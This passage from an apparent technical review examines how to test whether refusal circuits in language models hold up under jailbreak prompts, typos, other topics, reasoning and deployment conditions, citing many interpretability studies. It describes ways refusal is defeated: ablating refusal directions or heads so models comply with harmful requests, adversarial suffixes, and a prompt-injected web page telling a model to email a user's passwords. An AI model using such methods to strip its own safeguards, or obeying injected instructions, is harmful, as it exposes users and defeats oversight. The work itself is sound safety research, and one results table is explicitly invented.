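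The researchers then looked for the circuits that the model uses on the new prompts. These circuits reused all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. They added 10 edges when "Mary" appeared twice (a 92 per cent edge overlap with the original) and 20 when it appeared three times (85 per cent). They scored about 0.77 and 0.79 times the model's preference, so they were too weak instead of too strong. The search for extra edges started from the original circuit, which favours a high overlap, but the researchers also rescored the model's heads on the new prompts and found that the same ones mattered.

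Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. This is true of its components, since the same heads matter on all three kinds of prompt. But the circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour on all of them, because leaving out 10 of 120 edges made it too strong. An audit that compared only lists of heads would have found perfect agreement and missed this problem.

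### Jailbreak prompts as test inputs

A refusal circuit can seem to resist jailbreak prompts only because of how it is tested. A circuit found on plain requests may have no connections from the extra text in a jailbreak prompt, because none of the discovery prompts contained it. If the researcher replaces everything outside the circuit with average activations from plain requests, much of that text's influence disappears while the harmful request remains. The circuit then refuses even if the full model complies.

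To guard against this, the researcher can ablate with a harmless twin that keeps the jailbreak text and changes only the request, so that the parts outside the circuit still carry the jailbreak text's influence. The researcher can also restore the connections from the jailbreak text to heads already in the circuit, as Nainani and colleagues did for the second "Mary". If the circuit then matches the model better, it probably contained the right heads but lacked some of their inputs.

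Researchers can take test prompts from published collections such as WildJailbreak instead of writing new attacks. They run the full model and the circuit on each prompt, and the same judge labels both responses. A faithful circuit must comply whenever the full model does. Here is an invented result for 1,000 jailbreak prompts.

| | Circuit refuses | Circuit complies |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 650 | 50 |
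| Model complies | 200 | 100 |

The circuit agrees with the model on 750 prompts, only 50 more than the 700 on which a circuit that refused everything would agree. Of the 300 jailbreaks that work on the model, only 100 work on the circuit, so the circuit leaves out most of what makes them succeed. On the 50 prompts in the upper right cell, the circuit complies but the model refuses, with help from something outside the circuit. It is therefore better to report all four cells than a single rate of agreement.

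The judge needs clear rules for responses that neither refuse nor help. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) includes a widely used rubric from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. Under this rubric, the judge labels whether the model explicitly refuses, then rates how convincing and how specific the response is, each from 1 to 5. The judge gives the higher score when in doubt, so it may overrate a vague response. A model that complies but writes clumsily could still get low ratings, which is a reason to report the refusal label separately from the ratings.

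The worst-case method also works here. The researcher ranks the prompts by KL divergence, reads the worst ones, and looks for a shared feature, such as topic or style. Since almost any ten prompts have something in common, the researcher should test the suspected pattern on fresh prompts. The researcher should also try different harmless replacements, because the docstring circuit's failures came mostly from one corrupted prompt.

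A good explanation should also predict which jailbreaks succeed. Suppose the explanation is that jailbreaks reduce what the harm-detecting heads pass to the refusal heads. The researcher can measure this contribution on 500 jailbreak prompts, set a cutoff, and use it to predict the outcomes of another 500 before generating responses to them. If 30 per cent of jailbreaks succeed, always predicting failure would be right 70 per cent of the time, so the circuit-based predictions have to be more accurate than that. The researcher should also compare them with predictions from the full model's first-token refusal score, which takes little compute and requires no circuit.

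A signal could accurately predict whether an adversarial prompt succeeds without causing that success. To check, the researcher can run the model on a successful adversarial prompt and replace the detection heads' outputs with their values on the plain version of the request. If the explanation is right, the model should start refusing again, and doing the same to a matched set of other heads should have much less effect.

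Another approach is to search for the circuit on jailbreak prompts from the start. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) tried two search methods. Edge attribution patching did not find highly faithful circuits with fewer than 10 per cent of the model's edges, whereas a learned mask achieved a low loss at a similar size. When a circuit fails on jailbreak prompts, the search method may therefore be the cause. But the mask was trained to reduce that loss, so its circuit still needs testing on jailbreak prompts not used in the search.

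### Internal features under typos and jailbreak prompts

A signal can track jailbreak success without coming from a circuit. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (ICML 2026), Suresh, Stanley and colleagues looked for such signals with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The study's main idea is that an unusual input takes more features to describe.

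The researchers first trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories without typos, then tested it on stories with a typo in every word. One layer activated nearly 30 per cent more features on these stories than on clean text. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in only 5 per cent of the words lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1 to 74.9 per cent. Typos are therefore an easy way to test a refusal circuit on unusual prompts, because the request stays the same. They can change how a word splits into tokens, so the paired harmless prompt needs adjusting to match.

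Suresh and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 9,938 prompts from WildJailbreak and recorded the features active at the last token of each prompt. They then selected the 100 features most strongly correlated with jailbreak success. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these features, compared with 5.3 for failed ones.

Some of this gap arises because the researchers chose the features for their correlation with success. Their other finding, that successful jailbreaks activated more features in total, doesn't have this problem. But typos also activate extra features in harmless text, so a high count suggests that a prompt is unusual rather than that it is harmful.

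The researchers next fine-tuned the model so that successful jailbreaks produced the average feature activity of failed ones. On 1,988 held-out prompts from the same collection, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46 to 7 per cent. Refusals of harmless OR-Bench prompts fell slightly, from 3.5 to 3.0 per cent, so the model had not learned to refuse everything.

This is good evidence for a use claim about new prompts from WildJailbreak, but weaker evidence that the extra features caused the jailbreaks. The training target was the model's activity on prompts it refused, which includes whatever else leads to refusal. The same method improved question answering by 8.9 percentage points on error-filled speech transcripts and by 7.9 points on clean text, so most of the improvement on the transcripts was not specific to unusual inputs.

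The study covers features and not circuits, but its measurements could help describe where a circuit stops working. Suresh and colleagues define an energy score for an activation:

energy = e / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here e is the autoencoder's reconstruction error and s is the median error on its training data. For each feature i, zᵢ is its strength and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it was active. Rare features get more weight. A feature active on 1 per cent of examples has a weight of 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero. Adding typos to half the words in the children's stories raised the mean score from 527.9 to 568.7.

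A researcher could sort a refusal circuit's test prompts by this score and check whether the circuit's outputs differ more from the model's as the score rises. If they do, the researcher can limit the transfer claim to prompts below a certain score. If the differences are spread evenly across scores, the circuit's failures have some other cause.

### Proofs that cover a whole region of inputs

However many prompts a researcher samples, the circuit might fail on one they didn't sample. Formal verification tries to rule this out by proving a statement about every input in a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to circuits in image networks. The region contains a few sample images and every image that can be made from them by changing each pixel by up to a set amount. A circuit is robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full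 network's output for every image in that region.

To prove this, the researchers join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then bounds how far apart the two outputs can be. The search starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, accepting a removal only if the proof still succeeds. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but checked the tolerance only on the sample images.

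| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proved circuits were all robust because the search accepted only removals that passed this test. They were not much larger than the ordinary circuits, averaging 15.8 neurons on MNIST compared with 12.6. Agreement on the sample images was a poor guide to agreement on nearly identical ones, but a few extra components were enough to make the circuits agree on those too.

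Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit stays within the tolerance for every ablation value that images in the region could produce. Across the four tasks, only 33 to 63 per cent of circuits found with mean ablation passed this test. If a circuit must satisfy both guarantees and some further conditions hold, adding components can never make it fail. The refusal circuit described earlier did not have this property, and it became less faithful as it grew. However, one of the conditions is demanding, because it requires that the network could produce any mixture of activations from different inputs.

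These proofs are far from feasible for a refusal circuit. The MNIST network has about 10,500 parameters, while the chat models in refusal studies have billions, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. Larger regions also make the circuits less useful as simplifications. When the researchers allowed five times as much change per pixel on MNIST, the average proved circuit grew to about 29 of the network's 31 neurons.

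Text adds a further difficulty because prompts change by whole tokens, while pixels can change by tiny amounts. A small region around a prompt's internal representation would consist mostly of points that match no actual text, and it would probably exclude reworded requests and jailbreak prompts. Certified Circuits runs on language models, but its guarantee covers only edits to the discovery set.

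## Finding out whether refusal has one mechanism or several

Suppose a refusal circuit found on weapons requests fails its transfer test on fraud requests. Its faithfulness is 0.90 on weapons requests but only 0.50 on fraud requests. Ablating it lowers the model's refusal rate from 98 to 5 per cent on weapons requests, but only from 95 to 60 per cent on fraud requests. There are four likely causes of such a failure:

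- The circuit is incomplete. The model refuses both kinds of request in the same way, but the circuit omits parts that matter more for fraud.
- The model has another mechanism for fraud.
- A backup, mostly inactive in an ordinary run, takes over once the researcher ablates the circuit.
- The model doesn't recognise the harm in the new requests, so the refusal circuit receives little input.

In this example, the last cause is unlikely because the full model refuses 95 per cent of the fraud requests. A backup could explain the refusals that remain after the ablation, but not the low faithfulness, because the faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, including any backup. Other failures will be harder to diagnose, and several causes can combine. The table gives an experiment for each pair.

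| Causes to separate | Experiment | Result if the first is right | Result if the second is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete circuit or another mechanism | Find a fraud circuit, then ablate the edges that only the weapons circuit contains | Refusals of both topics fall | Only refusals of weapons requests fall |
| Incomplete circuit or backup | Measure what the omitted components contribute to fraud refusals before any ablation | They contribute a lot | They contribute little until the ablation |
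| Another mechanism or backup | Ablate the suspected components and leave the weapons circuit intact | Fraud refusals fall | Fraud refusals continue |
| Incomplete circuit or unrecognised harm | Measure the full model's internal harm signal on fraud requests | The signal is as strong as on weapons requests | The signal is weak |
| Another mechanism or unrecognised harm | Strengthen the harm signal on fraud requests, then ablate the weapons circuit | Refusals continue | Refusals appear, then disappear with the ablation |
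| Backup or unrecognised harm | Run the full model on fraud requests without any ablation | It refuses them | It mostly complies |

The first experiment also needs the reverse test, ablating the edges that only the fraud circuit contains. If each ablation affects only its own topic, there are probably two mechanisms. Comparing lists of the two circuits' parts would be much weaker evidence. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to choose the neurons most relevant to refusal. The two sets overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, yet either was enough to make the model refuse.

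### Backups and counterweights

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) named the tendency of models to compensate for ablations. When a model was recalling facts, ablating one attention layer made another contribute more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation, called self-repair, as the actual change in the output minus the expected change. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, so that ablating it would lower the score by 0.5 if nothing else changed. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components have made up 60 per cent of the loss.

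This measure uses only what a head writes directly to the output. Many refusal heads sit in the middle layers and probably act largely through later components, so the researcher should also record what each later component contributes before and after the ablation.

Ablating a component can lower a score less than expected even if no dormant backup becomes active. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which studies the name task, argues that apparent self-repair comes from components that already oppose each other in the ordinary run. For example, one head might add 3 to a score while a second head subtracts 1 in response. Ablating the first head removes its 3 but also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3.

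The dormant refusal features that Prakash and colleagues found are the best evidence of true backups in refusal, but other redundancy may be active all the time. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) looked for the components that carry the effect of steering a model towards or away from refusal. In four models, between 28 and 48 per cent of the components reproduced 88 to 101 per cent of the effect. The remaining components reproduced almost none of it in two models, but 18 per cent in Mistral-3.2-Small and 35 per cent in Qwen3-4B. In each of the latter two models, the two groups' shares of the effect add up to more than 100 per cent, which suggests that the groups partly duplicate each other.

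In a small forum experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the experimenter also claimed to find redundancy, this time across layers. Erasing each layer's own refusal direction made the model comply with 97 of 100 harmful requests. It complied with 98 when the erasure skipped layer 12, the source of the most effective single direction. The experimenter concluded that no single layer was necessary. But layer 13 receives layer 12's output, so erasing a similar direction there could undo most of layer 12's contribution. The result is weak evidence that other layers can replace layer 12.

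### Whether the model recognised the harm

To tell whether a model missed the harm in a request or recognised it and complied anyway, a researcher needs a measure of recognition that doesn't depend on refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for one in three chat models. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the chat template, which adds a few fixed tokens before the model's response.

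At the end of the request, prompts clustered mainly by whether they were harmful, but at the end of the template they clustered by whether the model refused them. For instance, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused clustered with harmless prompts at the first position and with refused prompts at the second. Removing the template tokens after the request also lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench, from 100 to 85 per cent in Llama 2, from 98 to 81 per cent in Qwen2 and from 96 to 59 per cent in Llama 3.

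The researchers turned these clusters into a harm score:

harm score = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

Here h is the activation at the end of the request, and the two μ's are the average activations there for harmful and harmless requests. Cosine similarity (cos) is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. If h has a cosine of 0.7 with the harmful average and 0.5 with the harmless one, the score is 0.2. A positive score counts as recognising harm. The researchers average the score over all layers. They compute a refusal score similarly at the end of the template, using the average activations for refused and accepted requests.

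Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94 per cent of them, and the refusal direction up to 100 per cent. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

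To test whether the two directions do different things, which refusal rates alone can't show, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." The models normally answered "No" for harmless requests. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

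This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is a common way to refuse. The refusal direction may favour negative words over positive ones, which could hide any effect on judgement.

Jailbreak prompts can defeat refusal at either stage. Adversarial suffixes and role-playing templates generally lowered the refusal score, although the harm score sometimes stayed high. Some persuasive rewordings also pushed the harm score below zero. If a circuit fails on a prompt that leaves the harm score high, the researcher should look at what happens after the model recognises harm, or at recognition itself if the harm score has fallen too.

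The harm score can also be wrong. Among harmful requests that the models accepted, it correctly labelled 94 per cent in Llama 2, 59 per cent in Llama 3 and 55 per cent in Qwen2, so a model may have recognised the harm even when the score is low. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so measuring at a single layer could make them look more or less separate than they are at other layers.

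### Different directions for different refusals

Recognising harm and refusing could still be two steps in one mechanism that handles every topic. Researchers have compared different kinds of refusal to test whether there are several mechanisms.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a refusal direction for each of 11 kinds of prompt. Some asked for help with crimes or for hateful content. Others were harmless but too vague to answer, or asked for something the model couldn't do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it was close to zero for several pairs. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest.

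A small forum experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat found a cosine similarity of about 0.35 between the directions for safety refusals and policy refusals. The safety prompts included requests for explosives, and the policy prompts included requests to reveal the system prompt. When the experimenters ablated the safety direction, the model accepted harmful safety prompts but still refused the policy ones. In a second test, the similarity was again 0.35 for weapons and fraud, but 0.79 for self-harm and fraud. Each direction in the second test came from only 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, so these directions may be noisy. Splitting one topic's prompts in half and comparing the directions from the two halves would show how much of the difference is noise.

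*Faithfulness to Refusal* reports a similar pattern among neurons. In Qwen3, the sets of neurons selected for hate and for crime had an overlap of 0.445, and the sets for medical and for legal requests had an overlap of 0.287. The overlap between a set from the first pair and a set from the second was at most 0.13. The paper predicts that one set of neurons found on hate and crime together could produce refusals of both, but does not test this.

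A low cosine does not establish that two directions belong to separate mechanisms. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions at right angles that nevertheless affected each other. Ablating one made the other weaker in later layers. Before that, they had shown that a model can have whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction of the form

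r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero

where the b's are n directions at right angles to one another. Every direction r in the cone has to pass two tests. Adding more of it must make refusal more likely, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions inside the cones worked poorly, especially in smaller models.

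They then searched for directions that were independent in a stricter sense, and found several. Under this definition, ablating either of two directions must leave the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the jailbreak success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and with four or more it was higher than when ablating the standard refusal direction. Ablating several standard directions taken from different layers gave no such improvement. They also found adversarial suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions and jailbroke the model 36 per cent of the time, so ordinary input tokens can affect that direction too.

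The improvement from joint ablation is good evidence that several signals contribute to refusal. But Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimised all the directions on the same target responses, which may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. They also didn't look for a separate direction for each topic. Several of the signals could be active on every harmful request, and a circuit that included them all might then transfer well from weapons to fraud.

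### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Different refusal directions often have similar effects when researchers add them to a model's activations. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tested all 11 of its directions on the same 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, every direction made the model refuse 92 to 100 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and 93 to 100 per cent of the harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it say that it wasn't human, and the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

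At these strengths the model refuses nearly everything, so the directions' effects can't differ much. Weaker steering would be a better test of whether they differ. The refusal rate rose slightly more gradually with the non-safety directions as the strength increased, but the trade-off between warranted and unwarranted refusals was similar.

The same paper's ablation results seem less consistent with a single mechanism. For each direction, the table gives the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model stopped refusing.

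| Ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Unsupported requests | 0.9 | 14.5 | 3.1 |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The paper concludes that the kinds of refusal share a substantial core. Geometry may explain part of the mixture's advantage. If 11 directions of equal length all had a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their average would have a cosine of √(6/11), or 0.74, with each, so ablating the average would remove more of a typical direction than ablating one of the other ten. The low figures for the safety direction are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that ablating it makes safety refusals collapse.

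Other evidence suggests that the single direction plays a larger role in refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the directions for refusing harmful requests were highly consistent across tasks. Ablating one general direction cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 68 to 20 per cent. However, the activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those for requests it answered, so these refusals may have a different cause.

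### Tracing refusal through the whole response

*What Drives Representation Steering?* provides more direct evidence, because it compares circuits as well as directions. To find which components turn an added refusal direction into a different response, the researchers compared a steered and an unsteered run on the same text and measured every position in the response where the two runs disagreed. The usual patching method compares two prompts and measures one output token.

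For example, suppose the model refuses a harmful request in the unsteered run but complies when the researchers subtract the refusal direction. The method then works as follows:

1. Generate and save the steered response, which might begin "Here is a plan".
2. At the first position, find the top token in each run, such as "Here" with steering and "I" without it.
3. Take the logit of "Here" minus the logit of "I" as the measure, and estimate how much each edge contributes to it with EAP-IG.
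4. Add "Here" to the text in both runs and repeat the comparison at the next position.
5. Skip any position where both runs have the same top token, because steering makes no difference there to measure.
6. Average each edge's effect over the remaining positions and over all the responses.

The researchers also ran the comparison on unsteered responses and on harmless requests that steering made the model refuse. The average doesn't measure every later choice equally, because once both runs contain "Here is a plan", the unsteered model may predict much of what follows.

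Small circuits reproduced at least 85 per cent of the steering effect in all three models.

| Model | Edges in the circuit | Edges considered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 900 | 8,790 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13,500 | 124,441 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 16,100 | 195,865 | 8% |

In Gemma and Llama, the researchers then compared three ways of obtaining a steering direction. One subtracts average activations, and the other two train the direction on examples. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent or more. Each circuit also worked well with the other two directions, while random circuits twice as large had faithfulness below 10 per cent.

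The overlap figure is containment, the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger one, so it isn't comparable with Jaccard overlap. Containment of 90 per cent corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.82 if the two circuits are the same size, but only 0.22 if they have 300 and 1,200 edges. The successful swaps are therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap is.

Most of the steering effect did not depend on changing which tokens the attention heads attended to. When the researchers fixed the attention patterns at their unsteered values, steering lost about 9 per cent of its effect on average, compared with 64 per cent when they fixed the information that the heads copied. Steering experiments may therefore miss something if a jailbreak prompt changes the attention patterns.

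The study has two limits for a transfer test. All three directions came from the same general concept of refusal, so the swaps don't show that weapons and fraud share a circuit. The researchers also considered only edges from the steering layer onwards, since the two runs are identical before it. In Gemma, this excludes everything before layer 15, where much of the computation for recognising harm may happen.

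### Separate inputs and a common output stage

The two bodies of evidence may describe different stages of the same process. Several harm-detecting mechanisms could feed one output stage that makes the model refuse. Directions for different topics would then differ because they contain information about the topic, but adding almost any of them would activate the same later components. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more across categories of risk than refusal directions did.

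*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also supports the view that refusal passes through a narrow bottleneck. In OLMo, an open model, swapping more dimensions of the internal representation of moral content between prompts had a growing effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off after the first dimension, which represents harm. In four model families, the activity at the template tokens, where the model decides whether to refuse, had only 8 to 15 effective dimensions. That is few for a model with thousands of dimensions, but they could still carry several refusal signals.

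A common output stage would not by itself explain why ablating most single directions had so little effect in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. It could do so if the stage responds to several signals and one is often enough to trigger refusal. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are compatible with that possibility.

The stages a circuit includes affect what a transfer test can show. A circuit found by steering in the middle layers could score well on weapons, fraud and self-harm prompts because all three use the same output stage. It would explain how the model refuses after detecting harm, but not why it failed to detect harm in a disguised fraud request.

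The researcher can test the stages separately. In the weapons and fraud example, the circuit's faithfulness on fraud was 0.50. The researcher first ablates everything outside the circuit in the later layers only, leaving the early layers intact. If faithfulness rises to 0.85, the later part of the weapons circuit works for fraud too, and the failure lies mostly in the early part. The researcher then ablates everything outside the circuit in the early layers only. If faithfulness stays near 0.50, that supports the same conclusion. Since no one knows in advance where one stage ends, the researcher should repeat both tests with several dividing layers.

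### Grouping prompts before the search

These tests require the researcher to guess which prompts might use different mechanisms. Topic is an obvious guess, but the model's mechanisms may not divide by topic. Rai and colleagues avoid this guess by grouping prompts according to the edges that matter for each one. For each prompt, they keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 per cent of the total contribution to the output, and record every edge as present or absent. They then compress these lists to 20 numbers per prompt and use a clustering algorithm to group the prompts before searching for circuits.

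On a mixture of name completion and repeated sequences in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven groups without using task labels, and each group contained prompts from only one of the two tasks. Each circuit worked well on one task and scored near zero on almost all examples of the other. But some of the groups did not correspond to an obvious difference in mechanism.

Wording can also determine the groups. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) clustered prompts from the name task and found that the groups largely followed the templates. In GPT-2 small, the prompts divided mainly by the order of the names. If all the weapons prompts in a refusal study were instructions and all the fraud prompts were questions, the method could separate them by sentence form, and the researcher might mistake this for a difference between topics.

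A better design would include weapons and fraud requests in both forms, with 200 prompts in each of the four combinations. If the prompts group by topic across both forms, the researcher has reason to test for separate mechanisms. If they group by sentence form, the weapons circuit may have failed because of the wording. The researcher should also find circuits for random groups of prompts, as a control. Grouping the prompts twice, once by edges from the early layers and once by edges from the later ones, would help test whether refusal has separate inputs and a common output stage. If it does, the early edges should divide the prompts by topic and the later edges should not.

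## Testing under deployment conditions

Most of the tests described so far cover only the model's immediate response to one short request. In deployment, users also paste in long documents, ask follow-up questions and let the model run programs, and developers keep replacing the weights. A refusal circuit that passes every held-out and adversarial test can still fail there because the input is unlike anything in the benchmark or because the model has changed.

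### What differs from a benchmark run

The refusal-circuit studies described above that are most relevant to this list examine changes to the weights. "None above" in the table means that none of the studies described above tested a refusal circuit in that condition, though other studies may have.

| Condition | What could change inside the model | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and chat template | Attention heads can draw on the developer's instructions and on the tokens that mark whose turn it is | Refusal rates with template tokens removed |
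| Many turns | The harm is spread over several messages, and the model's own earlier answers become part of the input | Probes, which are not circuits |
| Long context | The harmful request is a tiny share of the tokens that a head can attend to | Probes, which are not circuits |
| Tool calls | Harmful text can arrive in a tool's output, and the model can comply by acting | None above |
| Reasoning before the answer | The model decides after reading hundreds of tokens that it wrote itself | Heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models |
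| Other languages | Different early components may detect the harm | Arithmetic circuits, which overlap little between languages |
| Quantisation | Rounding the weights shifts every component's output slightly | None above |
| Sampling | Nothing changes until the model draws its first token, after which responses diverge | None above |
| Later fine-tuning | Any component can change | Comparisons of refusal directions and components |

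The chat template matters because models compute part of the refusal at its tokens. Zhao and colleagues lowered refusal rates just by removing the tokens after the request. If a developer changes the template, the tokens where some of the circuit's edges end may no longer exist. A system prompt can also change what the model ought to refuse, for example by saying that the users are security engineers. The researcher should therefore use the same system prompt for the full model and the circuit, and for both the harmful prompt and its harmless twin.

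When a model can call tools, it is better to measure refusal by the action the model takes than by the logit of "I". Suppose a user asks the model to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger. The harmful text is in the tool's output, so heads that attend to the end of the user's request may not detect it. The model's next token may also start a tool call instead of a sentence, in which case the logit of "I" is weak evidence of refusal.

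Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 values. Rounding the weights might move a refusal score by 0.3, which would hardly matter on a request that scores 4 but could reverse the decision on one that scores 0.1. To test this, the researcher can keep the saved list of edges, load the quantised weights, and run the full model and the circuit on the same prompts.

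Sampling doesn't affect the activations on the prompt, so it can't change a first-token score, but it does affect how often a user gets a refusal. If refusal tokens have 95 per cent of the first-token probability, a user who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one response that doesn't open with a refusal token. So the researcher should draw several responses per prompt at the temperature used in deployment.

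The response may not come from the model under study. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic puts separate safety classifiers in front of Claude Fable 5.2. When they block a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers it. Someone who tests only the finished product could attribute the older model's refusal to a circuit in Fable.

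### Refusal lost at the end of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A circuit measured at the first token of the output may then describe how the reasoning starts, while the model settles whether to refuse much later. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, followed refusal through the reasoning with a linear probe:

refusal score = σ(w·h + b)

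Here h is the activation at one token, w and b are numbers learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, using activations from the final token and the last layer. The refusals came from AdvBench and the ordinary responses from UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations. The probe was over 95 per cent accurate on validation examples from the same sources.

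They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning. In models that did badly on safety benchmarks, the score rose gradually, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the few fixed tokens that close the reasoning, just before the answer. Before this drop, which the researchers call the refusal cliff, the score was about as high as in related models that refused reliably. Some safer reasoning models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, had little or no cliff. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, the cliff was smaller and the models refused more often.

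To find the cause, Yin and colleagues isolated the output of each attention head at the cliff by setting the other heads in its layer to zero, then ran the probe on the result. A few heads strongly lowered the score. Ablating the strongest of these, chosen with a 3 per cent threshold, reduced the share of harmful responses to below 10 per cent. Without intervention, two of the models studied gave harmful responses to 19 to 38 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark.

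The ablation is better evidence than the probe because it changed what the models wrote, and that result doesn't depend on the probe being right. In the probe's training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every ordinary response a harmless one, so the probe could have learned to detect harm instead of an intention to refuse. Its high score during the reasoning might then mean only that the model had recognised the harm. The researchers also trained the probe on final tokens but applied it to tokens in the middle of the reasoning, where it may be less accurate. The ablation result could still be misleading, because garbled text also counts as harmless and the researchers warn that ablating many heads can make generation collapse. Ablating the same number of random heads and checking the responses to harmless requests would help rule out collapse as the explanation.

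They also used the size of the drop to choose training data. Fine-tuning on the 700 examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000, cut harmful responses to between 3 and 6 per cent, while fine-tuning on the full set cut them to between 1 and 2.5 per cent. Selecting examples with keyword rules or a judge model gave similar results but picked far more examples, so it is unclear whether choosing by drop size works better than choosing 700 examples at random.

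A circuit found while the model answers without reasoning could easily omit the heads that suppress refusal at the end of reasoning. Run alone, such a circuit would refuse where the full model complies, and its faithfulness would be above 1. To check this, the researcher can save the full model's reasoning, give the same text to the circuit, and compare the circuit with the model at the first token of the answer. The researcher should then have the circuit generate its own reasoning and answer. If it matches the model only when given the saved text, it reproduces the step from reasoning to answer but not the reasoning itself.

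The harmless twin is harder to construct here, because the model will reason differently about "table" than about "bomb", so the tokens won't line up. One could edit the saved reasoning to mention the harmless object while keeping its length the same. Mean ablation is another option, but switching to it also changes the claim under test.

### Probes as the nearest evidence from deployment

The most relevant results from a deployed model concern probes that detect harmful requests. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, rather than a circuit within the model. The model may never use the signal the probe reads, and a probe can fail on new prompts while the refusal circuit still works. Probes are still informative about transfer because researchers have tested them on much more realistic inputs than those used to test refusal circuits.

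In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on conversations in which harmful intent emerged over several turns, and on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives some of the error rates, in per cent. The last row is for a language model that reads the request and classifies it.

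| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-context attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe with a sliding window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 1.2 |
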